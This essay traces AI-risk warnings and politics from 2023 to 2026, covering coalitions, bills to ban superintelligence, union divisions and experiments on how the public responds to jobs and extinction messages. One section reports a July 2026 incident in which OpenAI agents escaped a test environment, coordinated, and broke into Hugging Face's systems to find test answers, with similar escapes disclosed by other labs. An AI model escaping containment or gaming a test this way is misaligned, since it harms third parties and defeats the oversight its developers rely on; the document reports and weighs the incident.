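Famous people had spoken about the risks of AI before 2023. Hawking, Musk and Hassabis signed a Future of Life Institute letter in January 2015 that asked only for more research on safety, and a year later the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, gave its Luddite Award to the "alarmists". In 2023 some of the field's founders changed their minds about the danger. Hinton announced in May that he was leaving Google so that he could speak freely, and said he no longer thought machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. In 2023 he too spoke of an existential risk, mainly from people misusing AI.

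Hinton was moved by how much faster language models had improved than he expected. Their progress did not show whether a more capable machine would escape control, and experts went on disagreeing about that. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments from interviews on a popular podcast. It found 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about extinction, and the two sides seldom disagreed about present facts. It also compared two guests from 2024. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, expected people to develop defences gradually, as they had against spam. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replied in effect that a single failure might be final, so the software would have to run without a fault for ever. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the lack of disagreement about present facts helps to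 explain why better chatbots did not end the argument.

The public's use of the technology probably did the most to change how people received the warning. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within two months of its release, so the public and politicians could see for themselves what such programs could do. The effect of this is hard to separate from the effect of experts changing their minds, because the same advances impressed both experts and the public.

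Governments responded faster than they had to warnings about leaded petrol. In November 2023 Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States set up institutes to test new models. Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international body like the one that inspects nuclear plants. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports the usual objections to the comparison, that AI has countless ordinary uses and is hard to detect. Joy had noted a similar difficulty in 2000, that the technologies he warned about did not divide clearly into commercial and military uses.

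In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI, whose head had signed the sentence about extinction, opposed it, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because he thought it ignored the risks from smaller models and might hold back the state's companies.

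## 2025 and 2026: jobs and catastrophe in one campaign

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI, brought trade unions, churches and conservative broadcasters into its campaign. The allies met in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January, according to the institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), and on 4 March they issued a list of principles, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

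Its signers included the American Federation of Teachers, the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. The Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed, as did PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign about the risk of human extinction. The individual signers included Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; Yoshua Bengio; and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had written about the handloom weavers' lost pay.

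The institute wrote the preamble, which describes a "race to replace" people, first as carers and companions and then in most jobs and decisions. The phrase suits a mixed coalition because it covers both job losses and humanity's loss of control. The 33 principles divide less evenly between these concerns. Seven aim to keep people in charge by requiring off-switches, forbidding systems that copy or improve themselves, and prohibiting superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Another seven would protect children, families and chatbot users, and seven more would make companies legally responsible for harm.

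The only principle that mentions work is that AI should not transform it without "democratic support". Another is that AI's benefits should be spread broadly. None covers pay, redundancies, retraining or the right to bargain.

The unions were asking for such things elsewhere. The AFL-CIO's own AI programme calls for good union jobs and opposes laws that would shield the industry from liability. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, called unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime" in a talk reported in the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*. She added that workers were "anti-greed", not against technology. Bill Joy had similarly told his readers in 2000 that he was not a Luddite.

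Union leaders also talked about more than jobs. In April several of them joined Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont to attack "AI oligarchs" (Axios, *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, 2026). Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said there that the issue was not just about jobs and that a human being should be in charge of society, "not a robot, and not a chatbot", according to the union.

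The institute published a poll of 1,004 likely voters with the declaration. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, reports that 83 per cent agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. The poll also found that 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, which is more informative because it concerns a particular ban rather than a principle hardly anyone would dispute.

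### Two bills

On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt construction of data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. Construction could resume only when the law ensured that AI was safe, that workers shared in the gains, and that data centres did not raise electricity prices or damage the environment. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes a race between countries to be first to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs, or first to build an AI that "destroys the planet". The bill proposed a single remedy for both lost jobs and catastrophe.

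On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and would commit the United States to seeking international agreements. Companies that broke the ban would lose the right to do business, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gives only safety reasons for the ban.

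The bill's sponsors have described its definition of superintelligence in two ways. The announcement refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower bar, covering systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of mental tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Under the lower bar, a company could reasonably ask whether the bill would make its current models illegal.

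Office workers have most reason to fear a machine that matches people across a broad range of mental tasks. The ban would therefore protect their jobs without mentioning employment, much as the ten-hours campaigners shortened men's working day through a limit on young people's hours.

| | Demands about work | Demands about safety | Demands that serve both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration, March | Broad sharing of gains; democratic support before AI transforms work | Off-switches, outside oversight, legal liability, protection of children | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it |
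| Data centre bill, March | Workers must share in the gains | AI must be safe and effective | Halt to new data centres |
| Superintelligence bill, September | None | Agency to monitor AI and remove dangerous abilities | Ban on superintelligence; pause in advanced AI |

A milder bill appeared on the same day as the ban. Common Dreams reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act, from one Democrat and one Republican, would have a federal standards body publish voluntary guidelines for companies that use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own.

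### The assembly in Washington

On 15 September the institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in a hotel a few blocks from the White House. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) lists the expected attendees, who included film actors, religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Sanders told the audience that society had had almost no say in the AI revolution, according to Democracy Now!'s *Bernie Sanders y Steve Bannon encabezan una “Asamblea Pro-Humanos”* (2026). Bannon spoke next. The organisers launched a coalition of more than fifty groups to lobby state legislatures from January, and called a national walkout for 20 October.

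Some of the fiercest criticism came from the far left. In *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), the World Socialist Web Site accused Sanders and the union leaders of giving the far right respectability. It also pointed out that the institute whose speakers denounced oligarchs had started with $10 million from Elon Musk and had received some $665 million in cryptocurrency from another rich donor. The money is awkward for the speakers, but Musk now runs an AI developer that the ban would restrict, so his old gift is poor evidence that the campaign serves him.

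Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, and that companies should police their own safety. President Trump blamed "negative forces" for the alarm and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Manchester's manufacturers had made a similar argument to Parliament in 1780, when they said that foreigners would use the spinning machines if Britain did not. The argument is stronger against a national ban than against an international one. Sanders and Casar also want an international ban, but nobody has agreed to one yet.

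### Unions with work to lose

Many trade unionists want the data centres built. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that spending on data-centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July. Without data centres, private spending on non-residential building would have been nearly 8 per cent lower in June than a year before. One electricians' branch in northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices. The building unions have signed agreements with OpenAI and fought state moratoriums.

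The teachers' union is divided in a different way. It signed the declaration, and Weingarten appeared at the event where Sanders presented his data centre bill, but she does not support a national moratorium. Her union also trains teachers to use AI, in partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. In August an official of the Virginia electricians defended data centres in *The New York Times*. The president of the office workers' union replied in the *Guardian* in September that labour should unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible.

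Both men could be right about their own members. In David Ricardo's example of the farmer, the harm came only in the year after his men built the machine. Electricians are now doing the building, while office workers worry about what will follow. Unlike in Ricardo's example, the builders and the people at risk belong to separate unions, so a federation that speaks for both has trouble taking a side. Shuler has concentrated on what the federation's members can agree on. She told Semafor that unions would try to influence state and local laws and make AI an issue in elections, and she was sceptical of a plan for AI companies to give the government a share of their stock.

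### Doubters on the left and in the safety movement

Many on the left think that talk of extinction is criti-hype, meaning criticism that flatters AI companies by exaggerating what they sell. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe AI as elaborate autocomplete. The British writer Richard Seymour called the risk "100 percent bullshit" in September 2026. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, answers them from the left. He admits that predictions of doom from the millennium bug, grey goo and the Large Hadron Collider all failed, but recalls that in Aesop's fable the wolf did come after the false alarms. He also points to people who warn about AI but don't sell it, such as the governor of the Bank of England, who worries about the banking system.

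Phillips is right that a warner's motive cannot settle whether the warning is true. The autocomplete argument has also weakened, because AI agents broke into another company's systems that summer, and that does harm whatever the program is called. Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing magazine, asked the harder question of how AI would kill everyone. The chemists who warned about the ozone layer could write out their mechanism in two lines. People who warn of extinction can describe several routes, including engineered viruses, but cannot show that any of them would kill everyone. That is a good reason to doubt confident estimates, but not a reason to be confident that the risk is zero.

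Allies may also dilute the demands of people whose main fear is extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed that the safety movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears. Politicians can then grant the easiest demand and ignore the rest. On the day of the assembly, the House was preparing to vote on a bill to protect households from higher electricity costs caused by data centres, which NPR described as a nod to voters' worries about AI. Ministers had done much the same in 1833, when they limited young children's hours and refused the ten-hour day.

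Eliezer Yudkowsky had refused to sign the 2023 letter, but Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, signed the 2026 declaration. Some of the movement's strictest members evidently thought a call to prohibit superintelligence was worth supporting despite what accompanied it.

### Whether the backlash will fail

An article in Transformer predicts that opposition to AI on economic grounds will prove, like Luddism, "noisy, full of drama and ultimately fruitless". Britain had as many as a million textile workers in the 1810s but never more than a few thousand active Luddites, and most people wanted cheaper cloth. Today a young lawyer may lose work to AI while everyone else pays lower legal fees. The article adds that graduates who complain now barely cared about self-checkout machines or automated factories.

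The best reason to expect a different outcome, given in the same article, is that AI threatens lawyers, doctors, accountants and writers, who make up a larger share of the population than ever and have far more influence over politics and the press than croppers or scribes had. A reader commenting on the article adds that such people shape the rules, and that the new trades which once absorbed displaced workers may now be open to automation too.

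There is some evidence of political force. According to Mills Rodrigo, seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, and measures against data centres succeeded in the November midterm elections. But people can vote against a data centre because of noise or electricity bills, so these results are weak evidence of the power of professionals who fear for their jobs. Many of those professionals also own shares whose value depends on AI doing well.

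Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises forecasts in which people slide into dependence on AI without resisting. He expects the prospect of very powerful AI alone to set off movements and counter-movements that could change AI's course, and he calls such a rupture a "social singularity". His argument is a useful correction to forecasts that leave out politics, but it does not establish which side would win. The Luddites also set off a counter-movement, which was backed by cavalry.

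Transformer sets a high standard for success by asking whether any group has ever entirely blocked a new technology in the long run. The factory reformers left the machines running and spent more than thirty years winning shorter hours and inspectors. Most of the declaration's principles similarly would regulate AI without blocking it. The call to prohibit superintelligence does aim to block a technology, but the history of looms and presses is a bad guide to it because nobody had built superintelligence when the campaign began, so no customers relied on it.

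### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out another view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. Inventors may improve a method quickly, they argue, but businesses need decades to reorganise around it. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI in the meantime by ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may touch. They therefore favour measures that help society withstand failures over drastic ones such as a ban.

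The history of machinery strongly supports the view that AI is a normal technology, since power looms took decades to replace the handloom weavers and ordinary inspection made boilers much safer. But normal technologies also ruined the hand-spinners and put lead into children's blood, so calling AI normal should not reassure anyone about jobs or health. AI may also spread faster than electric motors did, because a company can start using a program without rebuilding its premises.

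The disagreement with people who fear extinction is mainly about whether ordinary controls will keep working as the systems improve. Some evidence on this question appeared in 2026.

### The score on work

Several of the recent warnings have dates, so it is possible to say which are due.

| Who warned | What they foresaw | When | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | AI could remove half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent | Within one to five years | Nothing on that scale |
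| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, 2026 | AI could kill everyone, as its builders earnestly believe | By the end of the decade | Not yet due |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 2026 | A chance of human extinction above 10 per cent | Within ten years | Not yet due |

Mills Rodrigo notes that employers have cited AI in laying off tens of thousands of workers. An employer may find it easier to blame AI than to admit to poor sales, so AI could have caused fewer of these layoffs than employers claim. Even if it caused all of them, they would amount to fewer than one in a thousand American jobs.

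Layoff figures don't count jobs that employers stop filling. Victorian bootmaking shrank this way, as young men stopped entering the trade. The process is gentler than the one that ruined the handloom weavers, but all the harm falls on people looking for a first job, who have no employer to bargain with and seldom belong to a union.

Better evidence would come from comparing similar firms that adopted AI early and late, as Caprettini and Voth compared parishes with and without threshing machines. Until somebody does that on a large scale, the warning about particular jobs looks plausible but unproven. The larger warning, of mass unemployment, has not come true, though Amodei's five-year period does not end until 2030. Sam Altman, who said in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop", softened his predictions in May 2026.

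### The score on control

In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a test environment meant to isolate them. They reached the internet, communicated with one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while looking for the answers to a test. Sanders's office said that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also escaped from tests and reached outside networks.

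In August Casar led dozens of members of Congress in demanding that OpenAI and Anthropic release information about the lapses. He said in early September that the companies' executives had failed to answer most of his questions, according to Common Dreams. Both companies said they were open to some government regulation if their products got out of control.

These incidents bear out the warning Norbert Wiener gave in 1960. The agents pursued a goal people had set them, a good result on a test, in a way nobody wanted. They had also finished before anyone understood what they were doing, so an off switch would not have helped. Arthur Samuel could still reply that the agents had no will of their own. Sanders's office quoted some of their messages to each other, including "We should obey collective", but a program trained on human writing can produce such a line without meaning what a person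 would mean by it.

The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction. Nobody died, and the companies found and disclosed the breaches, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of ordinary monitoring. But the isolation that failed was also an ordinary measure, and it failed at several leading companies within a few months, which counts against their view. The companies also hold nearly all the evidence, as the makers of leaded petrol once did. This time they published some of it, but outsiders cannot tell how many incidents went unreported or unnoticed.

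### Insiders

The July breach helped persuade some of the people who build these systems to speak out. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, resigned in September and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* his complaint that Anthropic believed it was the only responsible laboratory and was therefore racing to get there first. Coxon said his colleagues' fears were "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at the company, publicly agreed with him and gave his estimate of more than 10 per cent.

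Coxon's resignation is hard to explain as salesmanship, since he gave up a job to make his point. It shows that he was sincere, but not that he was right. Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal judgement with no past cases behind it, unlike an insurer's figure for boilers. The insiders' testimony is most useful on what they could see for themselves, such as how the companies behave when safety and speed conflict.

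That month, leaders at both OpenAI and Anthropic also called for AI development to slow down, and Altman said that OpenAI had "needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security". Trump replied that the industry was exaggerating. A president who favoured the technology was dismissing its makers as alarmists, whereas in 1925 the makers of leaded petrol had been the ones offering reassurance.

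Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, if the technology outpaced its safeguards. OpenAI and Meta made similar promises in 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders's office complained in September that none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to back up its promise.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei said in February that he favoured trying to slow down if other countries did the same. Coxon said Anthropic's reason for continuing was that someone less careful would otherwise get there first. That could be true, but every laboratory can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all do, none will stop. No leading laboratory has yet tried a long pause while its rivals kept going.

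## What experiments show about AI risk messages

The alliance of 2026 assumed that people worried about jobs and people worried about catastrophe could campaign together. By then, several research teams had tested how the public responds to each kind of warning, and campaigners now cite the results when they argue over which to give first. But the teams measured different outcomes. A message can hold people's attention, change their beliefs, win their support for a policy, or get them to act, for example by signing a petition. A theme that succeeds on one of these can fail on another, so a claim that it "works" means little unless readers know which outcome the researchers measured.

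### Which warnings people pick

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (human extinction or something close to it). Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. This method, maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything as important.

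On average, messages about jobs did best, with children close behind. Messages about weapons did moderately well, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method only ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show whether people found the extinction messages unconvincing or just less gripping than the rest. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single weak one could distort the results. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for its theme. The extinction messages may also have ranked low because of their wording. Their low ranking across age groups doesn't rule this out, because every group chose from the same 18 messages.

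Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers with no link to their own lives, though they concede that they have no direct evidence of these effects for AI. Avoiding thoughts of death can't be the whole explanation, since warnings about weapons of mass destruction did better than warnings about extinction, and the people in their focus groups who talked about children kept returning to teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. The lack of a personal link fits the results better.

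The team wanted to know which messages would move people to act, but the survey measured only which ones people found compelling. Their focus groups gave a reason to doubt that compelling messages lead to action. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

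In 2023, critics complained that talk of extinction distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three experiments, run between February and June 2024, included 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They randomly assigned each person to read five headlines about catastrophe, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

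The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised it slightly. One result in the second experiment supported the critics, as people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment found no such drop. People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes, whichever headlines they had read.

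Hoes and Gilardi measured these opinions in a single sitting, so their result doesn't show the effect of years of such headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, adds that their result leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. This gap is serious because the critics were complaining about governments and companies at least as much as about the public. Other evidence about the public is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's result. In the survey *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2*, people who agreed more strongly that AI was a significant danger also tended to agree more strongly with statements about its present ethical problems.

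Longer texts can change readers' views more than headlines do. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles on the catastrophic risks of AI. Afterwards these readers thought AI was worse for society and had less faith that testing could make it safe. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed, and the evidence on whether they became more afraid of losing control of AI was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers and asked different questions about control and testing the second time, so some of the change may come from the questions.

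In one study, most of the 815 participants read ordinary explanations of AI in one of two versions. One version used phrases such as "how they think", and the other described the same systems without human terms. The difference had little or no effect on people's views, at least in the short run, so the content of a warning probably matters more than whether it describes AI in human terms.

### An hour at Harvard

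On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report how the audience's views changed. They asked people to choose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

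About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after. The median answer rose from the 40 to 60 per cent range to the 60 to 80 per cent range, but 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times, and the average rose by only six points, from about 51 to 57 per cent. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before raising their estimate and none lowering it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

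People who go to an evening lecture on that book are not typical. In 2023 AI researchers' median answer to a similar question was 5 per cent. The survey had no comparison group, the speaker co-wrote the paper, and people who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree. At most, the survey shows that an hour of argument can raise interested newcomers' estimates. It does not show whether the change lasted even a week.

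### A date for the end of work

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether warnings about AI taking jobs are more effective when the predicted date is nearer. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults. Some saw no forecast, and the rest read a short text in which experts predicted that AI could replace people in jobs from software engineering to nursing. The text gave the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060. Participants then estimated when AI would take their own and other people's jobs, said how worried they were, and rated policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

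The three forecasts together made people somewhat more worried about unemployment but did not change their views on policy, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Nearer dates did not generally worry people more. Only the 2060 forecast raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount. The researchers guessed that people found it more believable, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), but they did not test this. If they are right, a campaigner who gives an early date to create urgency loses credibility without gaining anything.

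The forecasts may have failed to shift policy views because they were about workers in general. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, told American workers the probability of job loss in their own occupation, and this changed how much tax and government support they wanted. Most people don't seem to apply the general warning to themselves. In January 2026, Toscano and Stone asked voters how worried they were that AI would take their job within two years (*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Institute for Family Studies, 2026). They found that 47 per cent were not worried at all and 27 per cent were fairly or very worried. Among parents, 38 per cent feared what AI would mean for their children's job prospects. The jobs theme may therefore do well in message tests because people are thinking of their children or the country.

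### Support for rules

People can support a safety rule without thinking a disaster is likely. Toscano and Stone asked whether companies should face major fines for particular harms. Seventy per cent said yes if an AI talked a depressed teenager into suicide, 70 per cent if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69 per cent if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. In the message test, harm to children had easily beaten extinction, but here a rogue AI drew about as much support for fines as harm to a child. This is probably because the question was whether companies should be fined if the harm happened, not how likely it was. A power plant shutdown is also much easier to picture than the end of humanity.

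The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems and 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than people until they could show they could control it. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and respondents could agree with such statements without giving anything up. The institute learned more by making people choose between policies.

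| Choice offered | Preferred | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | Standards, 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | Ban, 63% | 17% |

The same ban had the support of 63 per cent or 21 per cent of voters, depending on the alternative offered. Opposition to local data centres also fell, from 57 to 38 per cent, when the alternative was a data centre with safety rules and protection for workers. Many of the 69 per cent who told the Future of Life Institute's pollsters that they wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe may also be willing to settle for strict standards.

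Polls like these measure support, but they can't show that a warning produced it, because nobody in them read a warning first. Toscano and Stone ran one randomised test of political effects. They told each voter about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI, and asked whether it made them more or less likely to vote for that person. Candidates of both parties could expect to gain by supporting liability for companies that harm children. But voters are poor judges of what would change their vote, as Toscano and Stone acknowledge, and none of the positions was about extinction or lost jobs.

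### From saying to signing

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked why political parties had given AI so little attention. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A control group read nothing. The others each read a statement by a fictional politician who promised to protect workers from automation and AI, to promote the technology, or to do both.

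Among people who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that figure by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But the pessimistic statement raised support for particular measures, such as redistribution, little more than the others did.

Battiston and colleagues also offered people a choice of three real petitions on Change.org: one in favour of AI, one against and one balanced. The pessimistic statement, which warned about jobs, made people want something done but had no significant effect on their willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by three points or slightly more. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is therefore too broad, because it does not hold for the pessimistic statement.

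About 43 per cent of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent did, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. Some of that gap comes from the design, since the polling company allowed the link to the petitions only at the end of the survey. The researchers also could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so their results show only how each statement affected intentions.

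About two months later they questioned 2,991 of the participants again and detected no effect of the statements on their policy views. With about 750 people in each group, they could easily have missed a lasting effect of three points, but they would probably have detected the full 6.7 points.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties leave AI alone because it doesn't divide voters neatly. The statements moved people towards the middle, and most who signed a petition chose the balanced one. But *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, finds that beliefs about who wins and loses from AI already follow party lines and that politicians could easily exploit them. Both can be right, because a short statement from an invented politician is a weak test of what a real party could do over several years.

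Outside the laboratory, the forum essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares two events of early 2026. PauseAI's largest protest yet, in London, drew about 300 people. Over the same period, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre proposed for a small town in Pennsylvania, and the project was cancelled. The essay treats this as proof that warning of extinction is a poor way to recruit people. But signing a petition takes less effort than marching, and the neighbours were trying to stop one building by influencing a local decision. Their success is weak evidence for job warnings too, since data centres bring construction work. It suggests that people act when they can see what their action might achieve.

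### Company heads and a real incident

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI risk on focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial while they listened to show how they felt about each passage. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, one on 28 and 29 July and one on 13 and 20 August.

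The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Both conservatives and liberals now found catastrophe plausible.

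These were small focus groups, and Engagious does not say how many people took part. It also changed the script in several ways at once. The July script claimed that AI was making people "dumber". That didn't work because people who used AI didn't think it applied to them, so the August script said that AI was "dehumanizing" instead. The August script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed people who would have raised that objection.

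Even the main change combined two edits, as Engagious added an incident and removed the company heads. Conservatives may have warmed to the script partly because it no longer relied on their trust in Musk, Altman and Amodei. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to write four versions, one with both the incident and the company heads, one with neither, and one with each alone, and randomly assign people to them in the same week.

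The result is still plausible. It fits the power plant question and the history of steamboats, where a single explosion moved Congress more than years of deaths had. But an incident can persuade people of more than it proves, and a campaigner who uses the breach to make extinction feel real is relying on listeners not to notice this.

Engagious also found in July that people supported its six proposed measures, such as government testing and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation", and some of the men worried that China would not restrain itself. A campaign for such rules alone may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction, but a campaign to ban superintelligence probably does.

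### Opening with jobs

Many campaigners have concluded that warnings about AI should start with jobs and raise catastrophe later. The evidence for each theme seems to differ at each stage.

| | Warnings about jobs | Warnings about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The most compelling theme for Trippenbach and colleagues' respondents | Extinction was the least compelling theme in the same test |
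| Belief | Forecasts raised worry somewhat, UC Merced reports | Hoes and Gilardi's headlines made catastrophe seem more possible |
| Support for a policy | More people wanted politicians to act, Battiston and colleagues found, but support for particular measures hardly differed from other groups | AI Policy Institute found large majorities for safeguards but did not test the effect of a warning |
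| Action | Battiston and colleagues found no gain in willingness to sign | Hoes and Gilardi asked about petitions, but their article does not give the result |

Jobs are a good way to get people to listen, but nobody has shown that people who start listening because of jobs go on to take catastrophe more seriously. Engagious's recommended script opens with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, but no group in its research heard the catastrophe part without them. This order might help, have no effect, or make listeners feel that the speaker had used one subject to draw them into another.

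Trippenbach and colleagues hope for a different kind of transfer, through law. Anger about chatbots and teenagers might lead to compulsory testing, outside audits and legal liability, which would also help against larger dangers. They accept that it could just as easily lead only to age limits on chatbots. Rules on jobs overlap even less with safety, because retraining and unemployment pay do nothing to keep an AI system under control. Campaigners who open with jobs therefore need a demand that serves both purposes, as a pause or a limit on deployment might.

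Most of these experiments also took place before the breaches of July 2026. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from that year in which 55 to 77 per cent of Americans said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so we can't tell from the figures whether the breaches changed opinion. But a message that seemed far-fetched to Americans in 2025 may not seem so now.

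None of the researchers tested what happens to trust when a prediction fails. In Aesop's fable, the villagers stopped answering the boy who cried wolf after two or three false alarms. A campaign that warns of both job losses and catastrophe makes two sets of predictions, and the ones about jobs fall due first. If mass unemployment has not arrived by the date a campaigner gave, people may also stop believing that campaigner's warnings about losing control of AI, or they may judge the two claims separately.

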